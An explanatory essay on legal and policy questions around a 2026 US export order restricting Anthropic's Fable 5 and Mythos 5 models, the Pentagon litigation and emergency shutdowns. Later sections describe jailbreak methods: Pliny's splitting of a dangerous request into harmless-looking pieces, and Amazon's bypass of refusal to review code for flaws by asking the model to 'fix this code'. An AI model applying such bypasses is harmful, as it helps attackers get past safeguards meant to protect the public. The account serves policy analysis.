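Raz's fair hearings and independent courts correspond roughly to what American lawyers call due process. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without it. In practice, people usually ask for notice of what officials intend to do, the officials' reasons, a chance to answer in person or in writing, and a judge who can review the decision.

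How much of this the government owes depends on the case. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file. He could reply in writing beforehand, but could have a full hearing only afterwards, with back payments if he won. The Court held that this was enough. Judges weigh:

- the private interest at stake;
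- the risk that the procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

Anthropic has already won a case under this test, though not about the export letter. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its models in the middle of a military operation, but Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The judge found that the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked. Officials who label an organisation a security risk must first notify it, disclose their unclassified evidence and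 let it reply at least in writing, unless they can show a particular need for urgency.

#### Applied to a 90-minute deadline

Before a court weighed the two sides' interests, Anthropic would have to show that Commerce took away something the Constitution protects. That would be difficult, because the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic relied on its reputation, which officials had attacked in public, and its right to compete for government work. But Lutnick wrote privately and did not bar it from government contracts. Anthropic's best argument would probably have been its contracts with existing customers.

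If a court accepted that, Anthropic's interest would weigh heavily. It was losing its two newest products, one of them available to hundreds of millions of people, while preparing to sell shares to the public. The restriction was temporary, but nobody had said how long it would last.

The risk of error was considerable. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get from other models, which is a technical question that experts can test. Ninety minutes is hardly enough time to run such a comparison and discuss the results. Anthropic says it had only verbal evidence to respond to. It also apparently had little chance to respond to the reason Lutnick eventually cited, because it spent the afternoon arguing about jailbreaks and then received a letter about military intelligence.

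But officials believed that anyone with an account might obtain the hacking abilities of Mythos. In *What Washington must do*, the AI critic Gary Marcus asked why they allowed less than 24 hours rather than 72. Fable had been public for about three days, so another 24 hours would have lengthened the exposure by roughly a third, and another 72 would have doubled it. The danger of waiting depended on how many people knew the method. A day's delay carried little risk if only Amazon and the government did, but more if some of the other companies that reportedly called officials had also found it.

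Anthropic did get some process, since Amodei spoke to senior officials three times before the letter arrived. Due process can be quite informal. When a school suspends a pupil for up to ten days, the Supreme Court requires only that the school state the accusation, explain the evidence and listen to the pupil's side (*Goss v. Lopez*, 1975). The calls came close to meeting that standard for the bypass, but apparently not for the risk of military use.

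A judge would therefore probably have excused the lack of a formal hearing on 12 June if officials could prove they had to act that day. The following days, when Anthropic was offline and still had no written explanation, would have been harder to excuse. Reuters reported that the company's technical staff met officials almost every day, but those officials worked for the government that had issued the order, and they had no deadline for a decision.

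### Why courts see so little of export control

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The act requires agencies to consult the public before making most rules, and it lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. Congress removed most of these protections for export controls by exempting decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the 1946 act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and court review (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

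The exemption is older than the 2018 act. A 1979 export statute also contained one and, according to the National Academies, was the only major export control law that did. Congress has long given security agencies more freedom than others, and the 1946 act has its own exceptions for military and foreign affairs. But Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, observes that vastly more federal bodies work on security now than when Congress passed the 1946 act.

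Section 4821 has two exceptions, and the important one concerns civil penalties. Commerce can fine an exporter only after a formal hearing. Anthropic could not demand a hearing if it obeyed the letter, but it would have had a right to one if it had defied the letter and Commerce had tried to fine it. No sensible company would have defied the letter, because Lutnick had also threatened criminal penalties.

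Section 4821 does not mention the Constitution, so a company can still argue that officials denied it due process or punished its speech. It can also argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but judges rarely accept that argument. Katsas (2022), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, considered such a claim by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had blacklisted over alleged forced labour. The company argued that Congress had not authorised export restrictions for human rights abuses. It had to show that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory limit, and the court upheld the refusal to grant an injunction, according to a summary on Midpage.

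An argument that using a model is not an "export" would be hard to win under that standard, because the regulations leave room for dispute. Anthropic would have had a better chance with an argument based on the public consultation that Congress attached to the emerging-technology power, because the consultation looks more like a mandatory limit.

The exemption in section 4821 did not apply in the Pentagon case, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could also rule that the designation was arbitrary and violated the procurement statute. The court rejected the one claim that relied on *ultra vires* review. If Anthropic had challenged the export letter, it could not have used most of the statutory arguments that succeeded in California.

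#### Appealing to BIS itself

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Appeals and Judicial Review* sets out an internal appeal. Anyone directly harmed by a BIS action has 45 days to ask the under secretary to reconsider. The under secretary may hold an informal hearing, and must decide "within a reasonable time" and give written reasons. Several kinds of decision are excluded from appeal, such as refusals to take a company off the main blacklist, but the rules do not list "is informed" letters as an exclusion. Anthropic could therefore probably have appealed until 27 July.

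A company might not bother to appeal, because the order stays in effect during an appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it. The under secretary, Kessler, would also have been reviewing a letter signed by his own superior, Lutnick. Moloney (2025) finds similar weaknesses in BIS's blacklisting of foreign companies, which involves little transparency, long delays and limited court review.

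### Why the settlement left no ruling

Anthropic chose to negotiate, which probably got its models back faster than a lawsuit would have. Fable was offline for 18 days, while Anthropic's case against the Pentagon took six months to reach a final judgment, although the court had suspended the measures it challenged much earlier. Anthropic also had to consider its next model, which the same officials would review. When reporters asked about its customer Legion's lawsuit in June, the company said it was "grateful to the administration", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

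But a settlement binds only the parties to it. If a judge had ruled on whether Commerce can treat access to a model as an export, every developer would have known the answer. Anthropic would have borne the whole burden of getting that ruling while its competitors shared the benefit, so it had good reason to leave the case to someone else.

Legion sued but dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page by the law firm that represented Legion.

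The company might have been able to continue a lawsuit by arguing that Commerce could send another letter. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his case over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back. But a small company has little reason to pay for a lawsuit over a product it has already got back. Officials can therefore end most such cases by withdrawing the order before a judge rules.

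### When secrecy or surprise is necessary

The government's best reply is that fair procedure can defeat the purpose of an order. A suspected terrorist group that learns of a plan to freeze its money will move the money, so courts let officials freeze it before explaining why. Publishing the reasons for an order can also be dangerous. If Commerce had published exactly how to get past Fable's safeguards, it would have given attackers instructions.

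This is a strong argument against telling the public in advance, but a much weaker one against telling Anthropic. The company could not hide the model abroad as a group might hide money, and officials did warn it by phone hours before the letter. Anthropic was also not an obvious risk to trust with secrets, since the Pentagon had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, before their dispute.

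Courts and agencies have several ways to protect secrets without giving up on reasons altogether:

- Officials can disclose the unclassified part of their evidence and invite a written reply.
- A judge can read classified evidence privately. BIS's rules already provide for this, though the company then cannot answer what it has not seen.
- Lawyers with security clearances can see the evidence on the company's behalf. Britain uses special advocates, who can challenge secret evidence in court but generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent.
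- Officials can act first and give their reasons within a few days, with the order ending automatically if they do not.

BIS can already issue something close to the last of these, called a temporary denial order. It stops a company's exports without warning when officials expect an imminent violation. Officials have to explain in the order why they did not hold a hearing first, and it expires after at most 180 days unless they renew it. They publish the order, leaving out anything that would harm national security. Lutnick could not simply have used one against Anthropic, which was not accused of breaking any rule, but the procedure shows that export officials can act quickly and still give their reasons.

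### What Congress asked and what it heard

The two Democrats and two Republicans who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June sent him 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked about the legal basis and raised many of the due process questions a court would have asked: when officials first told Anthropic of their concern, whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and who would decide. They offered to hear sensitive material in a classified meeting.

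Kessler publicly explained the order at the July hearing, telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". In the answers that S&P Global reported, he did not describe the evidence of a military-intelligence risk or give criteria for lifting such an order.

In a 3 August letter, five Democratic senators were still asking for the government's standards for restricting a model and the "remedy and rebuttal process" open to a company, including notice, deadlines and appeals (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked how officials record the model changes they request informally, a question that would apply to the "many changes" OpenAI made to GPT-5.6. They gave the administration 30 days to respond and allowed it to put secret material in a classified annex.

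### Customers and foreign staff

Legion told the court that losing Fable had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, as did Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time.

American customers probably had no constitutional right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's public funding, and elderly residents who would have to move asked for a hearing first. The Supreme Court refused because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Legion's position was much the same, even if, as it claimed, it had a contractual right to use Fable.

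Foreign users can more plausibly argue that the order targeted them directly, since Lutnick named foreign persons as the people to exclude. The Fifth Amendment protects foreigners inside the United States, so a foreign Anthropic engineer in San Francisco could at least have argued that the order interfered with their job. American courts seldom extend due process to foreigners abroad, so a programmer in Toronto generally could not have made that kind of argument.

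Nobody could have held separate hearings for hundreds of millions of users. When a decision affects that many people, agencies normally publish a proposal and invite comments, as the emerging-technology provision requires. An emergency order leaves no time to do this first, but Commerce could have invited comments once Fable was offline. BIS's internal appeal might also have been open to customers and staff, because the rules let "any person directly and adversely affected" appeal, not just the company that receives the letter.

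## Equal treatment and the suspicion of retaliation

Anthropic was already suing the government when Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. In February 2026, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Three days after the Commerce order, Rozenshtein wrote that if Anthropic's account was right, the order was at best an overreaction and possibly another act of revenge.

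### Real differences, arbitrary selection and retaliation

Officials who act against one company may be doing any of these:

- Responding to a real difference. The company's model has an ability or a weakness that other models lack, and officials would treat any developer of such a model the same way.
- Selecting arbitrarily. Other companies are in the same position, but officials leave them alone for no good reason. They need not have a grudge, and may simply have heard about this company's model first.
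- Retaliating. Officials act because of something the company said or refused to do.

Officials may also have a genuine security concern but act on it faster because they dislike the company. A useful test is whether they would have done the same to a friendlier company with an identical model.

Nobody can directly observe why officials acted, so courts look for indirect evidence. If officials restrict one model and ignore comparable ones, they are probably not responding to a real difference, though they may know of one that the public doesn't. A penalty that arrives the day after a critical statement looks like retaliation unless something else happened at the same time. Officials sometimes announce their motives, but politicians also boast about decisions that other people made for other reasons. Skipped procedures may mean that officials had made up their minds in advance, or that they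 faced an emergency.

To win a retaliation claim under the First Amendment, a company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, used this test in a ruling excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Federal courts in California ask whether the speech was a "substantial motivating factor". If it was, the government must show that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

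A company that officials singled out arbitrarily, but without a grudge, would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Most of that act does not apply to export controls, but companies can still bring constitutional claims, so proof of motive matters more against BIS than against most agencies.

### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's usage policy for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand itself was not specific to Anthropic.

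Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The negotiations stayed polite in private while both sides argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI for surveillance and weapons. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

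When the two men met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

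Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered all agencies to stop using its technology. He gave them up to six months to stop and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the change. A little over an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He added that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban on contractors.

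Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, afterwards wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday 2 March, although Pentagon regulations assigned that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." According to News Anyway (2026), officials had reportedly never before publicly applied the designation to an American company. They generally reserve it for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

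### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic received two designation letters, each under a different statute, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. The company had to challenge them in different courts, and did so on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal procurement generally |
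| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Other measures in dispute | Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The Pentagon's decision of 3 June to reaffirm the designation |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge suspends the measures | 8 April: the judges refuse to suspend the designation |
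| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: the Pentagon wins by two votes to one |
| Position in November | The designation is void | The designation is in force |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that she observed that the Pentagon had praised and vetted Anthropic before the company raised its concerns publicly. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

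The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April denied Anthropic a stay, which would have suspended the designation until the court ruled on whether it was lawful. The judges accepted that Anthropic's challenge was substantial and that the company would probably lose money it could never recover. But they gave more weight to the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier of critical technology during an active conflict. They also found no proof that the dispute had discouraged Anthropic from speaking, and cited evidence that its refusal had been good for business. Amodei had told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that they were second in the app store.

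In August, Lin made her injunction permanent. She also refused the government a short pause, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). A month later, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion upholding the other designation.

The two rulings are partly compatible because the statutes differ. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. Lin applied a statute that required an adversary, and she found no reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already installed on military systems. The D.C. Circuit thought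 it enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates.

The courts disagreed more directly about procedure. Lin held that the Pentagon had to warn Anthropic and let it reply before designating it a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Pentagon had promptly told the company its reasons and given it a chance to contest them, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A company therefore cannot count on a hearing before officials label it a security risk.

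Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues instead that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a military risk even if it intends no harm. That risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to ban Claude across the government.

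On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month.

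### Whether Anthropic's speech caused the designation

Lin and Katsas both relied on timing but reached opposite conclusions. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon had nonetheless included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025, and had kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term, so Katsas concluded that the rejection had prompted the action.

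Lin replied in effect that the restrictions were old too. The Pentagon had accepted them for two years, and its records showed no concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She concluded that the publicity was the cause.

Timing can't settle the question, because Anthropic rejected the term and publicised the rejection at the same time. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas, since he threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and made the designation depend on the contract. But the government undermined this argument in California by saying it feared secret tampering whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the risk.

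Officials' words support Lin. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which has little to do with whether its software is safe. But Katsas thought Hegseth's insults had little bearing on whether his decision was lawful, and read Hegseth's post as mainly about the contract. Katsas does not discuss Michael's assessment in the passage that Reason reprints.

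Lin was also judging much broader measures than Katsas, who was considering only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. A dispute about military uses does not explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to give up Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated work. The rejected contract term probably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but anger at the company's public stance better explains why Trump and Hegseth went much further.

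### The removal of Collin Burns

In April the dispute apparently affected the government's own testing office, CAISI. Its director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic because of the dispute. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the post.

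A government can reasonably worry about a tester judging a former employer's models, even if he has given up his shares. But Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and the reported concern was only about Anthropic. If the *Post*'s account is right, a past connection with Anthropic had become a political liability two months before the June order. The account does not show that the officials who wrote the order shared the concern.

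### Whether the June order belongs to the same pattern

Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, writing that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic on 3 June, nine days before the order, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

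Some of the same officials were involved in both disputes. Bessent, who pressed Amodei to withdraw Fable, had announced in March that his department was dropping all Anthropic products. Parts of the Commerce Department had also removed them. But both departments were following the president's instruction, so the removals are little evidence of the officials' own views.

Hegseth's remark is weaker evidence of the motive for the June letter than his February post was of the motive for the designation. The post explained his own decision, but Lutnick signed the June letter. Hegseth's pleasure shows that Anthropic had an enemy in the cabinet, but it doesn't show why Commerce acted.

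The timing fits the security explanation better than retaliation, because Fable's release and Amazon's report of the bypass were both closer to the order than the Pentagon's decision was. Amodei had also published an essay on AI policy that month, but he argued in it that the government should be able to block dangerous models. His request in the essay for protection against "political favoritism" was much less provocative than February's public refusal. Anthropic's lawsuits against the government are a more plausible motive for retaliation, though no published evidence connects them with Lutnick's letter.

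Officials' treatment of other models provides evidence both for and against retaliation. Within two weeks they had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so they were willing to restrain another company's model. But OpenAI got a negotiated preview, while Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties. This may be because OpenAI had not yet launched its model and was already cooperating. The treatment of GPT-5.5 is harder to explain, because officials did not restrict it even though Anthropic says it could find the same flaws as Fable. Officials replied that GPT-5.5 fell short of Mythos, which would be a relevant difference if the bypass could have exposed more than the ability to find those flaws.

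Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, whereas the Pentagon's remaining designation has lasted nine months. Officials who wanted to cripple Anthropic would probably have kept the controls longer, but a quick settlement does not rule out retaliation. Lin thought Michael's friendly email was consistent with a government plan to punish Anthropic in public and then quietly make a deal. The June settlement, though, included a fix for the weakness officials had complained about.

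Parts of the government were also willing to work with Anthropic by then. In April, Amodei had held talks with senior White House officials that the company called productive, and the press reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos. This helped Anthropic in California, because agencies don't normally seek out a suspected saboteur's products, but it weakens the company's case about June, because it shows that officials could put the quarrel aside when they wanted to.

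On the public evidence, Anthropic would probably fail to prove that the June order was retaliation. It could easily show protected speech and serious harm, but not that the speech led to the harm. The most likely explanation is that the bypass prompted the order and that bad relations made officials less patient. Some of the officials' distrust, such as their suspicions about SK Telecom, had nothing to do with speech.

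Anthropic has a better case that officials selected it arbitrarily, because they had published no standard for comparing Fable with other models. But under export law, courts are least likely to hear that complaint.

### What other companies learn

#### Speaking and asking questions

Even if nobody acted out of spite in June, other developers cannot be sure of that. They have seen a company argue with the government in public, lose federal business and then lose its newest products for weeks.

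In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures against Anthropic would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. Trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment. The employees and associations all supported Anthropic, and Anthropic kept talking. Its popularity after the refusal suggests that defiance can even benefit a company. But a small company that depends on government contracts cannot expect a surge in app downloads to make up for losing them.

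Employees may also stop asking questions. Michael counted it against Anthropic that one of its executives had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers another reason for caution. If training a model to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating it, a developer may leave safeguards out of its government models or say less about them. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, officials could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

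#### Disclosing dangers

Suppose a developer finds a flaw and can choose whether to report it to officials. Reporting it brings a benefit *B*, such as technical help or goodwill, but there is a probability *p* that officials will restrict the model, at a cost *L* to the developer. If the developer considers only its own interests, it will report the flaw when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. If a restriction would cost $100 million, raising *p* from 1% to 10% raises the expected cost of reporting from $1 million to $10 million.

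A company that thinks officials dislike it will assume a higher *p*. Officials will then hear least from the companies they trust least, even if their dislike has never influenced a decision. A company that feels safe has less reason to hide a flaw, but also less reason to fix it quickly.

Staying silent carries its own risk, because somebody else may report the flaw. That risk encourages honesty, but it also gives rivals a weapon.

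#### Reporting a rival

A company that reports a competitor's flaw spends little and may quickly gain customers if officials act. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department, though nothing in the court record suggests that OpenAI caused the break.

Amazon's report in June is a poor example of this behaviour, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and told the company too. The unnamed companies that reportedly called officials might be better examples.

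A company that reports a rival out of self-interest can still be right, and officials would be foolish to ignore the report. But they will hear most about the companies with the most determined rivals, and may assume another model is safe because nobody has complained about it. Testing the reported method on all the leading models before acting would correct some of this bias. It would also make reporting less attractive as a tactic, since the reporting company's own model might fail the same test.

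## When an emergency justifies acting without settled rules

Testing a reported bypass on every leading model takes time, and on 12 June officials believed they had none. If they were right, they had a good excuse for skipping steps that would otherwise have been reasonable. An emergency that could justify this has three features:

- Severity. The harm would be large and hard to reverse, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals.
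- Imminence. The harm is likely to happen before officials could finish a normal procedure.
- No slower remedy. Nothing that takes longer, such as a repair by the developer, would still prevent most of the harm.

If a developer can repair a flaw before attackers are likely to use it, officials have a serious problem but not an emergency. It is only fair to judge them by what they could have known at the time, since a false alarm can look real for a few hours.

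### The argument for discretion

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic defence of acting without rules in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He used the word prerogative for a ruler's "power to act according to discretion, for the public good", without legal authority and sometimes against the law. For example, a ruler may pull down an innocent person's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. Locke argued that legislatures are too large and slow to handle such cases and that no lawmaker can foresee them all.

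The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made a modern version of the argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

1. In an emergency, governments have to trade some liberty for security, and delay costs more than usual.
2. The executive has more secret information than judges or legislators and can act faster.
3. Officials make mistakes, but judges who know less are unlikely to correct them reliably.

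Posner and Vermeule conclude that courts and legislatures should mostly defer to the executive during an emergency. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion restrain a president much more than law does.

The second premise fits the June order well, because the NSA could examine Amazon's findings much faster than a judge. But public opinion was a weak restraint. Commerce did not publish its reasons, and the people it excluded were foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. Locke also relied on the people to judge whether a ruler had used prerogative for their good, but they can't do that without knowing what happened.

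The main reply is that lawmakers can foresee that emergencies will happen and make rules for them in advance. The Roman republic let a dictator take charge in a crisis, normally for no more than six months. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting a president act alone for a short time, after which the emergency powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them by larger and larger majorities.

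The June crisis was easy to foresee in general terms, since Anthropic expected someone to get past Fable's safeguards eventually. Officials could have decided beforehand who would assess a reported bypass, even though nobody could have predicted the exact method.

Posner and Vermeule could answer that emergency laws restrain presidents less than legislators hope. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to bring long-running emergencies under control, but an emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later. This is a good reason to doubt that a statute would stop a determined president, but a weaker reason to have no statute, since even a loose one can settle who decides and when an order ends. Locke himself thought that a people could limit prerogative by law if rulers abused it.

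### Three invented cases

An emergency can be real even when shutting down the model would do nothing about it, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Severe and imminent? | Would a slower remedy work? | Does switching off the service help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals are using a universal jailbreak to attack hospitals | Yes | Probably not, because they can open new accounts as fast as the developer closes them | Yes, unless they can get an equally capable model elsewhere |
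| Researchers report a narrow jailbreak, and other public models give the same answers without one | No, because attackers gain almost nothing | Yes, the developer can repair it | Hardly at all |
| Thieves have copied the model's weights | Yes | Perhaps not | No, because they can run the model on their own computers |

Only the universal jailbreak justifies an immediate shutdown. Even then, the criminals would still know about any software flaws they had already found. If the weights were stolen, a shutdown could make matters worse by taking the model away from defenders just as attackers get it. If the thieves were still copying the weights, the developer should disconnect the computers that store them but might not have to stop serving customers.

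The June case was close to the narrow jailbreak if Anthropic was right about the bypass, and more serious if officials were right. However, no public evidence shows that anyone used Amazon's method in an attack.

Officials had some reason to expect attempts to jailbreak Fable. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* reports that on 10 June a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, announced that Fable was "liberated". Pliny claimed to have obtained restricted material on hacking, chemistry and explosives, and said the most effective method was to split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces and reassemble the answers. But Pliny's example was a recipe for methamphetamine that had been in the scientific literature for decades, which shows little about hacking. Anthropic said on 30 June that every Fable jailbreak reported by then was minor.

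### A simple rule for shutdowns

A shutdown pays if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of serious misuse while the model stays up, *H* is the harm the misuse would do, *s* is the share of the risk that the shutdown removes, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 2%, *H* is $5 billion and *C* is $50 million. The expected harm, *p* × *H*, is $100 million. If no other model offers attackers the same abilities, *s* might be 0.9, and the shutdown would prevent $90 million of expected harm, more than its cost. If attackers can easily switch to another model, *s* might be only 0.1, and the shutdown would prevent $10 million, less than its cost. The shutdown breaks even at *s* = 0.5.

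Much of the June dispute was about *s*. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, argues that Mythos's abilities were no longer confined to one model. Krikorian cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. But Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, so there may have been a real gap on harder tasks.

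The value of *s* also falls over time as other developers catch up. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, even a very effective shutdown gains less than a year.

#### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the chance of misuse and the harm from a shutdown as fixed, but both depend on how long the shutdown lasts. Some of the harm occurs within the first hour, when customers learn that the service can disappear. The chance of misuse may grow each day as more people learn the method.

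This calculation also depends on officials being able to estimate the numbers. A small chance of an enormous disaster can dominate the result. For example, a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster would add $100 million to the expected harm, as much as everything else in the invented example. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so an official who wants a shutdown can nearly always find a number that justifies one, while the developer has an incentive to choose a lower number.

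If the model also helps defenders, *C* should include the attacks they would have prevented with it, which are as hard to estimate as the attacks in *H*. *C* should also include the damage to trust in later American models. The R Street Institute worries that, having used export controls in this way once, the government will be able to use them against any company that becomes inconvenient.

Finally, the rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. It also doesn't settle whether officials have the legal power to order a shutdown or whether a measure that causes smaller losses would be enough.

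### What the shutdown cost defenders

Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, describes the bypass in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave Fable some code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but repaired it when asked to "fix this code". After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs.

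Moussouris argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Kahn points out that the request is just as useful to an attacker, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Moussouris judges that defenders gain more than attackers do.

Security teams lost Fable for 18 days. Krikorian gives examples of what similar models can do for them. Firefox's developers fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of the browser. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs to 281 open-source projects, but their maintainers had fixed only 97.

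These figures suggest that a short interruption in finding new bugs did little harm, since maintainers already had about 1,500 waiting. Losing help with repairs may have done more. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many attacks Fable would have prevented in those 18 days.

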